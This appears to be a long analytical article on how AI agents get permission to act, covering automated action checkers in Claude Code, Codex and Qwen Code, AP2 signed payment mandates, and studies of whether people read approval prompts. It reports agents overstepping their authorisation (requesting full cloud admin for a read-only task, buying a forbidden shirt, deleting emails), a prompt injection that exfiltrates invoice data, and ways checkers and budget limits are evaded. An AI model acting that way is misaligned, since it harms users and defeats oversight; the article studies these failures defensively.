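A user can also forbid actions in conversation. If the user writes "don't push", the checker blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban, even if the agent concludes that a condition for pushing has been met. However, the checker rereads such instructions from the conversation each time, and Anthropic warns that compaction can remove them. Summer Yue gave this explanation for the deleted emails. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a guarantee to write a deny rule instead.

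The maker of an outside tool can also mark it as requiring the user, and Claude Code then asks the user directly without consulting the checker. A payment company could use this to keep its own confirmation step while the rest of the session runs automatically.

A model has a real advantage in comparing what a user asked for with what an action would do. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude Code for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the company's cloud account. The model checking the action detected the mismatch. An exact approval step would have guaranteed that the agent assigned the role shown on the approval card, but to catch the mismatch, the user would have had to know what that role allowed.

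### What Codex and Qwen Code show their checkers

OpenAI runs Codex in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands. The reviewer steps in only when the agent requests an action that needs approval, such as reaching the internet. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses 7. After those refusals, the agent finds a safer route in 4 cases and asks the user in 3. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of 3.

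The companies disagree about what a checker should read. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that receives the tool results and the agent's messages to the user, both of which Anthropic removes. Qwen Code's *Auto Mode* follows a two-stage design like Anthropic's but passes on even less:

| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checker receives | User's messages, most tool calls, project instructions | User's messages, agent's updates, relevant tool calls and results | User's messages and tool calls, with some arguments cut |
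| The software withholds | Agent's prose and tool results | Agent's hidden reasoning | Agent's prose, tool results and most arguments to third-party tools |
| Repeated blocks | After 3 in a row or 20 in a session, the user decides | After 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews, the agent's turn ends | After 3 in a row, the user decides on the next call |

In the payment to Dana, if a tool had listed both Danas, the Codex reviewer could read that list and detect the ambiguity. It could also run its own read-only check, though OpenAI says it rarely does. But it would also read any instruction an attacker had planted in the tool's results.

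Unless the maker of a third-party tool chooses otherwise, the Qwen Code checker receives only the tool's name, so it would judge "send_payment" without the payee or the amount. This keeps private details away from the checker. According to Qwen Code, it blocks most such calls unless the user has written an allow-rule for the tool. But the allow-rule skips the checker, so a user who writes one to make payments work loses the review of every payment.

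Codex also differs in that its reviewer rates the user's authorisation and the action's risk separately, according to *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The reviewer can therefore approve an action it considers poorly authorised if the likely harm seems small. Under the strict reading of "the request is the authorisation", low risk should not make up for missing permission.

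If the Codex reviewer refuses an action the user wants, the user can select it from a list and approve it for one retry. The approval applies to that exact action, but the reviewer also examines the retry and can refuse again.

### From an experiment to the normal setting

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in March 2026, first to customers on its Team plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented the feature as a middle path between constant prompts and no checks, but still recommended using it in isolated environments. It warned that the checker might allow a risky action when the user's intent was ambiguous.

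Auto mode became the default in Claude Code on 14 August, as Hall reported in *PSA* (2026). On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would also become the default in most Claude apps the following week, for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, although organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law still start with manual approval.

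Within about seven months, an optional setting for programmers had become the usual one for people using Claude for other work. Most of Anthropic's published evidence for the change is about Claude Code.

### The argument as premises

The case for intent detection rests on five claims:

1. A request authorises the actions that it plainly covers. *This is a judgment about what authorisation means.*
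2. Asking again about those actions seldom prevents harm. *This is factual.*
3. People who face too many prompts loosen the checks or turn them off. *This is factual.*
4. A model can tell well enough which actions a request covers. *This is factual, apart from deciding what counts as well enough.*
5. A check that makes some mistakes but stays on protects people better than a stricter check that they turn off. *This is partly factual and partly a judgment about how bad the mistakes would be.*

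If all five hold, a model should read the request and interrupt the user only when the proposed action goes beyond it.

Few people would reject the opening claim outright, but it depends heavily on what "plainly" means. "Send her the 240 I owe" plainly covers a payment of 240, but not the details the agent filled in itself.

Anthropic bases its claim that asking again adds little on a study in which 1,053 paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The claim about the model's accuracy is harder to defend, because Yang and colleagues found that the checkers in all three products let through more than half of the unauthorised actions when requests did not state their limits.

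Anthropic's figures on allow-rules and bypassed checks support the claim that people find ways to avoid prompts, at least when every shell command triggers one. The figures are much weaker evidence about prompts for irreversible actions alone, which by Anthropic's count are fewer than one in a hundred. People who would not tolerate hundreds of prompts might tolerate a handful.

A little arithmetic shows what the last claim depends on. Suppose a strict check catches a share *c* of unauthorised actions while it is on, and it is on for a share *s* of them. A model that always stays on and catches a share *m* prevents more of them when

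```
m > c × s
```

If the strict check catches every unauthorised action while it is on, but a quarter of them happen while it is off, it stops 75%, so a model that catches 83% does better. If only a tenth happen while it is off, the strict check stops 90% and does better than the model. The comparison also changes if the user can't turn the strict check off. ChatGPT Wallet requires a check for every purchase, so *s* is 1 within the wallet, although an annoyed user could still give the agent a card number some other way. The formula also counts all actions equally, which makes little sense when one missed action could delete a scratch file and another could empty a bank account.

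The companies that make this argument benefit if people accept it. Agents that seldom stop get more work done and give customers a reason to use them more. Anthropic reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, and that business users who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. This commercial interest does not make the safety figures wrong, and both companies publish their checkers' misses. But Anthropic chose to compare its checker with ordinary users clicking through prompts, who are easier to beat than a careful person answering a few well-designed ones.

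### Where the sellers still want a person

Anthropic does not recommend relying on auto mode when a mistake would have very serious consequences. In its August announcement, the company tells users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business runs on.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, which covers Claude's browser extension, deals with cases closer to the payment to Dana. It suggests that users supervise closely, or return to manual approval, when the work involves money, important files or messages sent in their name. Yet automatic approval is the default in the extension's newer side panel, so the user has to notice that a task is risky and change the setting. Anthropic's argument for auto mode is that users are not that attentive.

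The company leaves users no choice about some actions. The guide lists purchases, financial transactions and deleting emails among the things Claude may not do in the browser in any mode. OpenAI similarly lets a model approve commands in Codex but not purchases in ChatGPT Wallet.

Some of the customers Vorwerck interviewed draw similar lines. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, checks each tool call by hand when working on production systems. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, uses auto mode in every session. Magnussen does not want Claude to speak to other people unsupervised, and so wrote a rule in advance that stops auto mode from approving Slack messages or emails.

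## The case for limits approved in advance

Supporters of the third view would use limits set in advance mainly to give permission, unlike Evan Magnussen's rule against unsupervised Slack messages, which only forbids. The user approves an instruction once, together with limits that software can check, such as a list of shops and a maximum price. The agent then acts within those limits without asking again.

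Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and founder of Integria AI, argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026) that an agent that needs approval for every purchase is only a faster checkout button. Wagman was responding to the launch of ChatGPT Wallet, which requires such approval. Wagman expects users to approve the instruction instead of the transaction, and OpenAI also expects this to happen eventually.

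The argument is strongest for purchases that have to happen while the user is away. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the examples of buying a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100 and buying two concert tickets as soon as they become available. If the tickets go on sale while the user is asleep, an agent that waits for a fingerprint will probably lose them. The argument is weaker when the user is nearby. Once an agent has compared forty hotels, it has already saved the user most of the effort, and the user can approve its choice in a few seconds.

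### Two signed records

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, turns the idea into a technical standard. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. AP2 centres on the mandate, a digitally signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy.

Under the current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, every purchase involves two mandates:

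- The checkout mandate covers the goods. It goes to the shop and contains the order, which the shop has already signed.
- The payment mandate covers the money. It names the payee, the amount and the card or other payment method, and it goes to the companies that handle the payment.

Both contain the same hash of the shop's order, so an attacker can't attach a payment approval to a different order. Because they are separate, the payment companies don't need to see what the user bought.

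The agent drafts the mandates, but it can't approve them for the user. The user approves them on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen run by ordinary software without a language model. The screen shows the mandates' contents, gets the user's consent, for example with a fingerprint, and creates the signature.

The signing key can belong to the user or to the company that provides the agent. If it belongs to the company, the signature shows only that the company vouches for the user's consent. That may satisfy a shop, but it is weaker evidence if the user and the company later disagree about what the user approved. AP2 requires the company to keep the key where the agent can use it only by going through the screen.

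These precautions rest on the pessimistic assumption that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, so AP2 treats every agent as a possible attacker. The limits should cap the damage even if a planted instruction takes over an agent.

### With the user present or absent

What the user signs depends on whether they will be there when the agent pays:

| | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
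| The user approves | One finished order | Limits on future orders |
| Signature on the final mandates | The user's, or the provider's on the user's behalf | The agent's |
| Why the shop can rely on it | The user saw this order | The user's signed limits name the agent's key |

In AP2, a mandate is "open" while it contains only limits and "closed" once it covers a particular order. In the documentation's example, a user who wants limited-edition trainers approves an open mandate for one product from one shop, at up to $200, which expires after an hour. The agent finds the trainers for $199 and signs the closed mandates itself, the first of them 13 seconds after the open one.

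Before completing the sale, the shop makes three checks:

1. It verifies the signatures. If the user is absent, it needs both the approved limits and the agent's signature on the order, made with the key that the limits name.
2. It computes the hash of its own order and compares it with the one in the mandate. If anything in the order has changed, the two will differ.
3. It tests the order against every limit in the open checkout mandate. A limit that its software doesn't recognise counts as a failure.

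The shop must run these checks in ordinary code, even if a model handles the rest of the sale. If the shop can't evaluate one of the limits, it can ask that the user come back and approve the finished order. The company that supplies the payment method runs similar checks on the payment mandate before it releases anything the agent can spend.

The documentation for UCP, a shopping standard that works with AP2, requires the signature on the checkout mandate to also cover the shop's signature. This makes it hard for either side to claim later that the terms were different.

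Only some wishes fit into this format. The user in the concert example also wants seats close to the main stage. AP2 defines limits on shops, products, payees, payment methods, amounts, dates and repeat purchases, but not on distance from the stage. Someone would have to turn the wish into a list of acceptable tickets, or define a new kind of limit that the seller's software also supports.

### A payee list and a budget

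Suppose a user wants an agent to keep the kitchen stocked for a month. The open payment mandate, simplified and with invented shops, might contain:

```
allowed payees     Green Basket (id m_42), Corner Grocer (id m_17)
amount range       at most 120 USD per order
agent recurrence   on demand, at most 6 orders
budget             400 USD in total
expires            30 days after signing
agent key          the only key that can close this mandate
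```

An order passes the budget limit only if its amount, added to everything the agent has already spent under the mandate, comes to no more than 400. Over the month, the checks might go like this:

| Proposed order | Already spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Green Basket (m_42), 110 | 0 | Allowed |
| Green Basket (m_42), 135 | 110 | Refused, over 120 |
| Corner Grocer (m_17), 118 | 110 | Allowed |
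| "Green Basket" (m_99), 60 | 228 | Refused, ID not on the list |
| Green Basket (m_42), 115 | 228 | Allowed |
| Corner Grocer (m_17), 80 | 343 | Refused, total would be 423 |

The payment company can check the payee and order size using only the mandate and the order. To check the budget and the number of orders, it also needs a record of earlier purchases. If it tracks both the total spent and the number of orders, the agent can spend at most 400 dollars. If it counts orders but doesn't add up the amounts, the agent can spend six times 120, or 720 dollars. If it tracks neither, the agent can keep placing orders of up to 120 dollars until the mandate expires.

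Even a simple limit can be set wrongly. AP2's documentation defines the maximum order size in cents, and its trainers example correctly writes $200 as 20000. Another example gives 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. A developer who confused the two units could set a limit a hundred times too high or too low.

### What held and what did not

Kodathala and colleagues attacked AP2's reference software, running version 0.2.0 locally with made-up data. Every attack on the signed limits failed. A second, negative amount could not make a large payment look small, because the protocol has a single field for the amount. A misleading display name could not redirect a payment, because the software matches the shop's ID. The researchers also failed to change a payee or currency that the user had already fixed.

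AP2's sample approval card was weaker. It shows the payee's name, which the merchant chooses, while the limit applies to the payee's ID. The card doesn't restrict the name's length or deal with invisible characters, so two different payees can look the same. In the kitchen example, a user might approve a list containing the false Green Basket, and the software would then enforce that list exactly.

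The budget also had the gap described above. It limited total spending only if the integrator, the developer who builds AP2 into a product, stored earlier payments and added them up. Otherwise, two payments that were each below the budget both passed, even if their sum exceeded it. Kodathala and colleagues attribute both weaknesses to the sample code and integrators, not to the signed mandates.

Most users would probably rely on the budget limit, but they can't tell from the approval card whether anything is tracking the total spent. In the researchers' own gateway, attacks in which an agent split a large payment into small pieces succeeded every time without a combined limit and never with one. By default, the gateway requires a fresh approval after five actions or 200 dollars within ten minutes, whatever the user has allowed in advance.

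### Permission for similar actions

That gateway also offers standing permissions, which let a user approve later actions in advance within stated limits. When approving a payment or message, the user can tick "allow similar". The gateway then caps the amount, limits the length of any free text, and fixes every other detail, including the recipient. The permission covers one tool in one session and has an expiry date, a maximum number of uses and a maximum total.

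Kodathala and colleagues used the Tamarin prover to prove that an action under a standing permission keeps the approved recipient and stays within the approved amount. The proof doesn't cover free text, so a standing permission to email Dana controls who receives the messages and how long they are, but not their content.

The researchers then simulated a compromised agent that tried to use a permission for one recipient to reach another. They compared their gateway with a version that showed the same card but didn't offer standing permissions:

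| Simulated approver | Attacks that succeeded without standing permissions | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive, but sometimes misses a small change | 20% | 0% |
| Careless, approves 30% of cards unread | 30% | 70% |

The attentive approver never let the attack through when a standing permission was in place, but overlooked the changed address a fifth of the time when the redirected message arrived as an ordinary approval card. The careless approver did worse with standing permissions, because approving one unread also approved its later uses.

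These results come from one attack, with 20 runs in each setting and error rates the researchers chose. They don't show how often real people make either mistake, and the researchers tested their own gateway, not AP2. The results suggest that approving limits in advance makes a single decision matter more, which helps only if the user makes that decision carefully.

Standing permissions save effort only when a user's tasks repeat. In another of the researchers' simulations, based on the AgentDojo tasks, standing permissions made no difference because none of the tasks called for a similar action twice. A permission to spend up to a set amount on groceries each month would be used much more often.

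### The shirt the agent was told not to buy

The main objection to mandates is that a signature proves what the user authorised but doesn't prove that the agent understood it. Aviv and colleagues make the same argument in a security analysis of AP2, which Kodathala and colleagues cite. Wagman, who wants mandates, also concedes the point.

In Fortune, the researcher Aashis Luitel imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent finds one and orders it anyway. The retailer's records show an order from the user's account, the agent provider's records show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's records show the charge. All three may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task.

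In Luitel's account, the retailer accepts the order because the agent has a valid access token, a digital pass that the user may have approved weeks earlier. The instruction not to buy never leaves the agent provider's system. Luitel proposes that the provider turn each request into limits that other companies can enforce, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", and have the user approve those limits before the agent starts.

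A mandate would help here if the retailer required one, because the user hasn't approved a purchase and the agent would have nothing valid to show. If the agent misread the request and drafted a mandate to buy, the user could notice the error on the approval screen.

If the user had already signed a mandate for clothes costing up to $30 each, the shirt would pass every check, because the retailer checks last week's mandate and "do not buy it" appears only in today's conversation. Somebody would have to cancel or narrow the mandate when the user gives the new instruction. AP2 recommends that agents give users a way to manage their active mandates, but a user who has just said "do not buy it" is unlikely to think of using it.

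The payment to the wrong Dana has the same problem. AP2 treats payees as merchants and isn't meant for bank transfers between people, but a bank could apply similar limits. If the user listed both Danas as payees with a limit of 300 dollars each, a payment of 240 dollars to either would pass. The limits would stop a payment of 2,400 dollars or one to a stranger, but they wouldn't stop the agent from paying the wrong Dana, the mistake it is most likely to make.

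In Wagman's example, an agent has a budget of $5,000 to book a family holiday. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts an offer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The user authorised every payment, and every seller delivered what the agent ordered.

Wagman proposes a fuller mandate that records the user's priorities, the trade-offs they would accept and the situations in which the agent must ask, such as before booking anything nonrefundable. This last condition restores the exact approval step for the purchases that are hardest to undo, and software could enforce it wherever sellers label their fares reliably. A condition like "near the beach" is harder for software to enforce. The user can turn it into a number, such as ten minutes on foot, or let a model judge what is near enough, which again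 relies on intent detection.

Limits also don't stop an agent from choosing badly within them. Under a $200 cap, the agent can pay $199 for shoes that another shop sells for $150. OpenAI takes no cut of ChatGPT Wallet purchases at launch, but Wagman warns that a platform that earned money from merchants would have a conflict of interest that its users couldn't see.

### Who bears the loss

If an agent breaks a signed limit and the sale still goes through, the user can point to a shop or payment company that failed to make its checks. If the agent stays within the limits but buys the wrong thing, the same records are likely to count against the user. AP2 provides this evidence but leaves disputes to others.

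Who should pay in the second case is unsettled. Wells Fargo tells its customers that they are responsible for their agents. At The Clearing House's annual conference in November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. PYMNTS, which covered the panel, also reported that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase, so the user's chances of winning a dispute may depend on which type of card the agent used.

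Members of the US House of Representatives asked payment companies this question on 2 December. According to PYMNTS's *FIS and Adyen Press Congress on AI Liability and Scam Warnings* (2026), the payment technology company FIS told the members to look to existing payment rules. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect agents to test the limits of existing consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

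The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law on electronic contracts that most US states have adopted, addresses a similar problem. Section 10 applies when a person makes an error while dealing with another party's automated system, such as ordering eleven shirts instead of one. If the system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error, the person can undo the transaction, provided they promptly report the error, take reasonable steps to return the goods and have not benefited from them.

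The rule doesn't apply well to Luitel's shirt order. The user made no error in dealing with the retailer's system, because the user's own agent placed the order. Many shops also show a review page before payment, which may count as an opportunity to correct the order even if only the agent saw it. A court could read the section more generously, but a user can't rely on that.

Senator Mark Warner introduced a US Senate bill on related questions, the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), on 21 July 2026. The official text (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026) is the version from that date, and the bill does not appear to have advanced since.

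The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes four main parts. Users could delegate their access to online platforms to an agent, and platforms would have to let registered agents operate. Agents would owe users duties on data use, privacy and cybersecurity that users could not waive, and the agents' providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission. None of the four parts determines who bears the loss from an authorised but unwanted purchase.

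The bill would improve the evidence. Luitel explains that it would generally require agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also direct NIST, the US standards agency, to identify or develop ways of verifying that a user had delegated authority. But it would not expressly require records that connect the user's instruction to the retailer's order and the payment, the records missing in the shirt example.

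Wagman wants a rule for who bears a loss to be set before disputes arise, perhaps by assigning each loss to whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. The card industry did something similar when it made the party that had not adopted chip technology bear certain counterfeit-fraud losses. In the shirt case, that party would probably be the agent's provider, which had the instruction not to buy. In the holiday case, it might be the provider, the airline whose agent removed the bags, or a user who never said which weekend. Wagman doubts that the companies now writing the payment standards will settle this themselves, since each would prefer that someone else bear the loss.

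## Do people read what they approve?

A fingerprint on each purchase and a signature on a mandate both depend on someone looking at a screen and noticing if something on it is wrong.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic ran the largest recent test of this, hiring 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. They answered permission prompts while working in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The vendor recorded each answer, and Anthropic compared the answers with its auto mode checker's decisions on the same commands.

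The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The checker blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the checker blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that the checker allowed. The other cells follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Checker allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
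| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers added little as a backstop, catching only 6 of the 116 commands that the checker wrongly allowed, about 5%. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been unrelated to the checker's, so some commands were probably hard for both to recognise. Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only 6 more than the checker alone.

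People also did worse later in a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The checker's rate stayed flat. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop, but people who click quickly also get through more prompts, so the group that reached the fiftieth may have included more of them.

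### How far the result carries

The code wasn't the testers' own, so they had little to lose and were probably less careful. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier banking experiment in which two thirds of the people playing a role ignored every sign of danger, compared with one third of those using their own passwords. If real stakes also doubled the share of testers who noticed a dangerous command, it would rise from 13.6% to about 27%, still far below the checker's rate.

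The prompts were also frequent and took one click to dismiss. A person who answers fifty harmless questions in an afternoon gets into the habit of saying yes. Anthropic did not test typed codes or rare, distinctive prompts, such as a payment prompt that appears once a day, looks different from everything else on the screen and asks for a fingerprint. There is some reason to expect people to take more care with these. The software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) watched their agents more closely when a task felt riskier, although trust, time and fatigue also made a difference.

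Some of the failure may come from what a prompt displays. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that 31 involved approval prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. The commands in Anthropic's study were recognizably dangerous, but testers had to stop and read the command line to see this.

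A more basic difference is that the study measured whether people recognise danger, while the payment to the wrong Dana doesn't look dangerous. The user can catch it only by remembering who was at dinner, which the checker doesn't know. The testers had no such private knowledge about the swapped command, so they couldn't use the main advantage a person has over a model.

Anthropic does not say how many harmless commands the testers or the checker refused in this study, and a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic earlier reported a false-block rate of 0.4% from its own staff's use, which suggests that the checker was not blocking everything.

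The company also published the study in the announcement that made its checker the default, so it had a commercial interest in the results. Willison, an independent software developer who has long warned about prompt injection, accepts that people asked to click "OK" every few steps will not stay safe. He also points out that the checker let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about planted instructions.

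The study is good evidence that people review frequent technical prompts poorly, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they would read a payment approval card that appears once a day.

### Approvals in real use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are safe, so someone who read every prompt carefully would also approve nearly all of them, and the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

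According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval before starting work, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Users evidently do read some of what an agent shows them. Plans arrive less often than permission prompts, are written in ordinary language and describe choices users have opinions about. However, rejecting a plan often means asking for a different approach, so the 39% does not measure how many dangerous plans people would catch. It does suggest that an approval card should look more like a short plan than a shell command.

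Even careful review seems to become less strict with repetition. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews that 400 people made over about seven months of code AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. They also wrote 22% fewer comments per review on specific lines of code, and the people whose approvals rose most tended to be those whose comments fell most.

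Better code could explain the rising approvals, and Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly. They found that submissions were not getting smaller, and that approvals of code written by humans fell in the same projects over the same period. Reviewers' median response time rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of their reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half, perhaps because of a growing backlog. Some of the reviewers' trust may have been justified, but fewer comments and slower responses seem more consistent with people reading less.

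Anthropic has one comparison of manual approval and auto mode based on harm in real sessions. It used Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to such use. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database.

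This comparison may mislead because both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and the safety systems may not have flagged the two kinds at the same rate. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the systems flagged 1,000 manual ones and 3,000 in auto mode. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, and auto mode would be slightly worse. If the systems flagged auto mode sessions less often than manual ones, auto mode's advantage would be larger than it looks. Auto mode was also optional at the time, so people who chose it may have done different work. And many users had allow-rules that let some commands run without a prompt, so a harmful action in a manual session may have run without anyone being asked to approve it.

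### Everyday actions in plain words

People did better in a study that more closely resembles the payment to Dana. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recruited people who did not work in software and analysed data from 113 of them. Each participant supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, an airport trip and the follow-up. The agent proposed 18 actions, 11 that the day's tasks required and 7 that went beyond them. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount.

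Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the extra actions and allowed 94% of the required ones. They averaged about eight seconds per decision. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and the table includes their answers only when their own rule was "ask".

| Action nobody had requested | Approved by people asked about everything | Approved by people whose rule said "ask" |
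|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |

People asked about every action clearly distinguished between them. They nearly always allowed the phone call, which many would find helpful, and usually refused to allow an announcement that the house was empty. Excluding the call, they blocked about 68% of the extra actions. Some approvals were not mistakes, because a person who reads the insurance prompt and decides to buy it has authorised the purchase, even though the original task didn't mention it.

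The catch rate is more than four times that in Anthropic's study, but the conditions were easier. More than a third of the actions went beyond the task, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. Sessions lasted only about eleven minutes, and no real money or data was at stake.

Participants who set rules did worse. They blocked about 40% of the extra actions, and of the 148 that went through, they had approved 133 at the prompt. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most of the decisions. Yan cannot say why they then approved so readily. Setting a rule may have made them feel they had already taken the precaution. Some of this group also joined later and were not randomly assigned, so part of the difference could come from differences between the participants. Participants reported feeling in control under every design.

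Cutting the number of prompts did not obviously help. For a third group, a model approved eight actions in advance and correctly left all seven that went beyond the task for participants to decide. These participants saw 10 prompts instead of 18, and a larger share of those prompts deserved a refusal. They blocked 53.9% of the actions that went beyond the task, slightly less than people who had to review every action. Ten prompts in eleven minutes is still a lot, so this doesn't rule out a benefit from prompts that are rare. But it is a reason not to assume that people will check each prompt more carefully when a filter shows them fewer.

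### Getting people to look

Long before AI agents existed, researchers studied whether people read security warnings. When people repeatedly ignore a warning and nothing bad happens, they start responding to it automatically. This is called habituation, and it can make them miss a change in the warning's content.

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested ways of breaking the habit in 2012 and 2013. In one experiment, people who thought they were reviewing online games saw what looked like a request from Windows to install software. The publisher was listed as Microsoft for some and "Miicr0s0ft" for others. With an ordinary dialog, 63% installed the software from the real name and 61% from the fake one. When people had to type the publisher's name before installing, 60% still accepted the real one, but only 32% accepted the fake.

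Typing the name made people look at it, but did not always change their decision. Of the 31 people who typed the fake name and installed anyway, 23 could later pick the name out of a list. In pilot tests, people who had noticed the error often explained that their antivirus software made them feel safe.

Another of their experiments created the habit deliberately. Participants answered the same dialog over and over for two and a half minutes. Then a line of text that had never mattered changed to an instruction to press "No", which would let them finish early. The share who obeyed the first time it appeared depended on what the dialog demanded:

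- With an ordinary dialog, 14% noticed.
- When the text was highlighted in yellow and black, 15% noticed.
- When an animation led to the text and the "Yes" button stayed disabled for a few seconds, 59% noticed.
- When people had to retype the text, 73% noticed.

Bright colours hardly helped, but a short delay gave much of the benefit of typing. The task involved no security decision, and people annoyed by the extra work may have been more eager to try a newly available "No" button, so real gains could be smaller. A year later, in *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues repeated the experiment and added a group who had seen the dialog only a few times. More repetition cut the share who noticed the change to a third when the dialog was ordinary, but made no difference with the two designs that forced people to interact with the changed text.

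Someone who types a confirmation code from a text message has to read the code, but can miss a wrong payee or amount beside it. *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*, by AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, tested almost exactly this with a simulated online bank. The bank texted customers an authorisation code together with the destination account number, and in some payments the researchers altered the account number as an attacker would. Finextra's *SMS banking passwords fail to stop hackers* reports that the attack succeeded in 21% of cases when five or more digits were different and in 61% when only one was.

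The text message gave these customers the information they needed to catch the fraud, much as European payment rules now require. Most caught the obvious changes, which is far better than Anthropic's testers did. But the confirmation step made them copy the code, the one part of the message that could not reveal the fraud. A payment screen could instead ask the user to type the payee's surname or the amount. Someone who owes money to Dana Ruiz has a fair chance of noticing the mistake if they have to type "Kessler", but they could type 481 926 without thinking about the payee at all.

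Such a step would annoy people, and that can stop legitimate actions as well as bad ones. When Bravo-Lillo and colleagues required typing to grant a harmless permission, 7 of 30 people granted it, compared with 47 of 82 who saw an ordinary dialog. The group that had to type was small, but a drop that large would make typing a poor requirement for shell commands, though still a reasonable one for unusually large transfers.

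### A permitted step that completes a forbidden task

Unlike in the earlier examples, the approver sometimes can't spot the problem from what is on the screen, because it lies in what happened earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. A planted instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, but the message would disclose the data the user said to hold back.

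They call this a cumulative failure because each step is acceptable alone but the combination is not. An approval tied to the exact action doesn't prevent it, because the user would approve sending report.csv to the auditor and the agent would do exactly that.

In a test of four approval screens, 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media each used one screen to make 12 decisions, for 960 in all. Half the decisions were about harmless requests and half were about violations. Some violations were cumulative, and others were visible in the request itself.

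| What the screen showed | Violations approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The action with its exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a log of every earlier step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

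In the invoice case, the last screen would show a statement that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. The statement would link to the steps that supported it. The screen would not label the action a violation, so the user would still have to compare it with the restriction.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is less certain whether organising the same facts around the consequence helped further. After adjustment, volunteers who saw the consequence approved 7.9 percentage points fewer violations than those who saw the log, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. They also decided about five seconds faster. When violations depended on several earlier steps, volunteers did equally badly with both screens, approving 7 of 30 on each.

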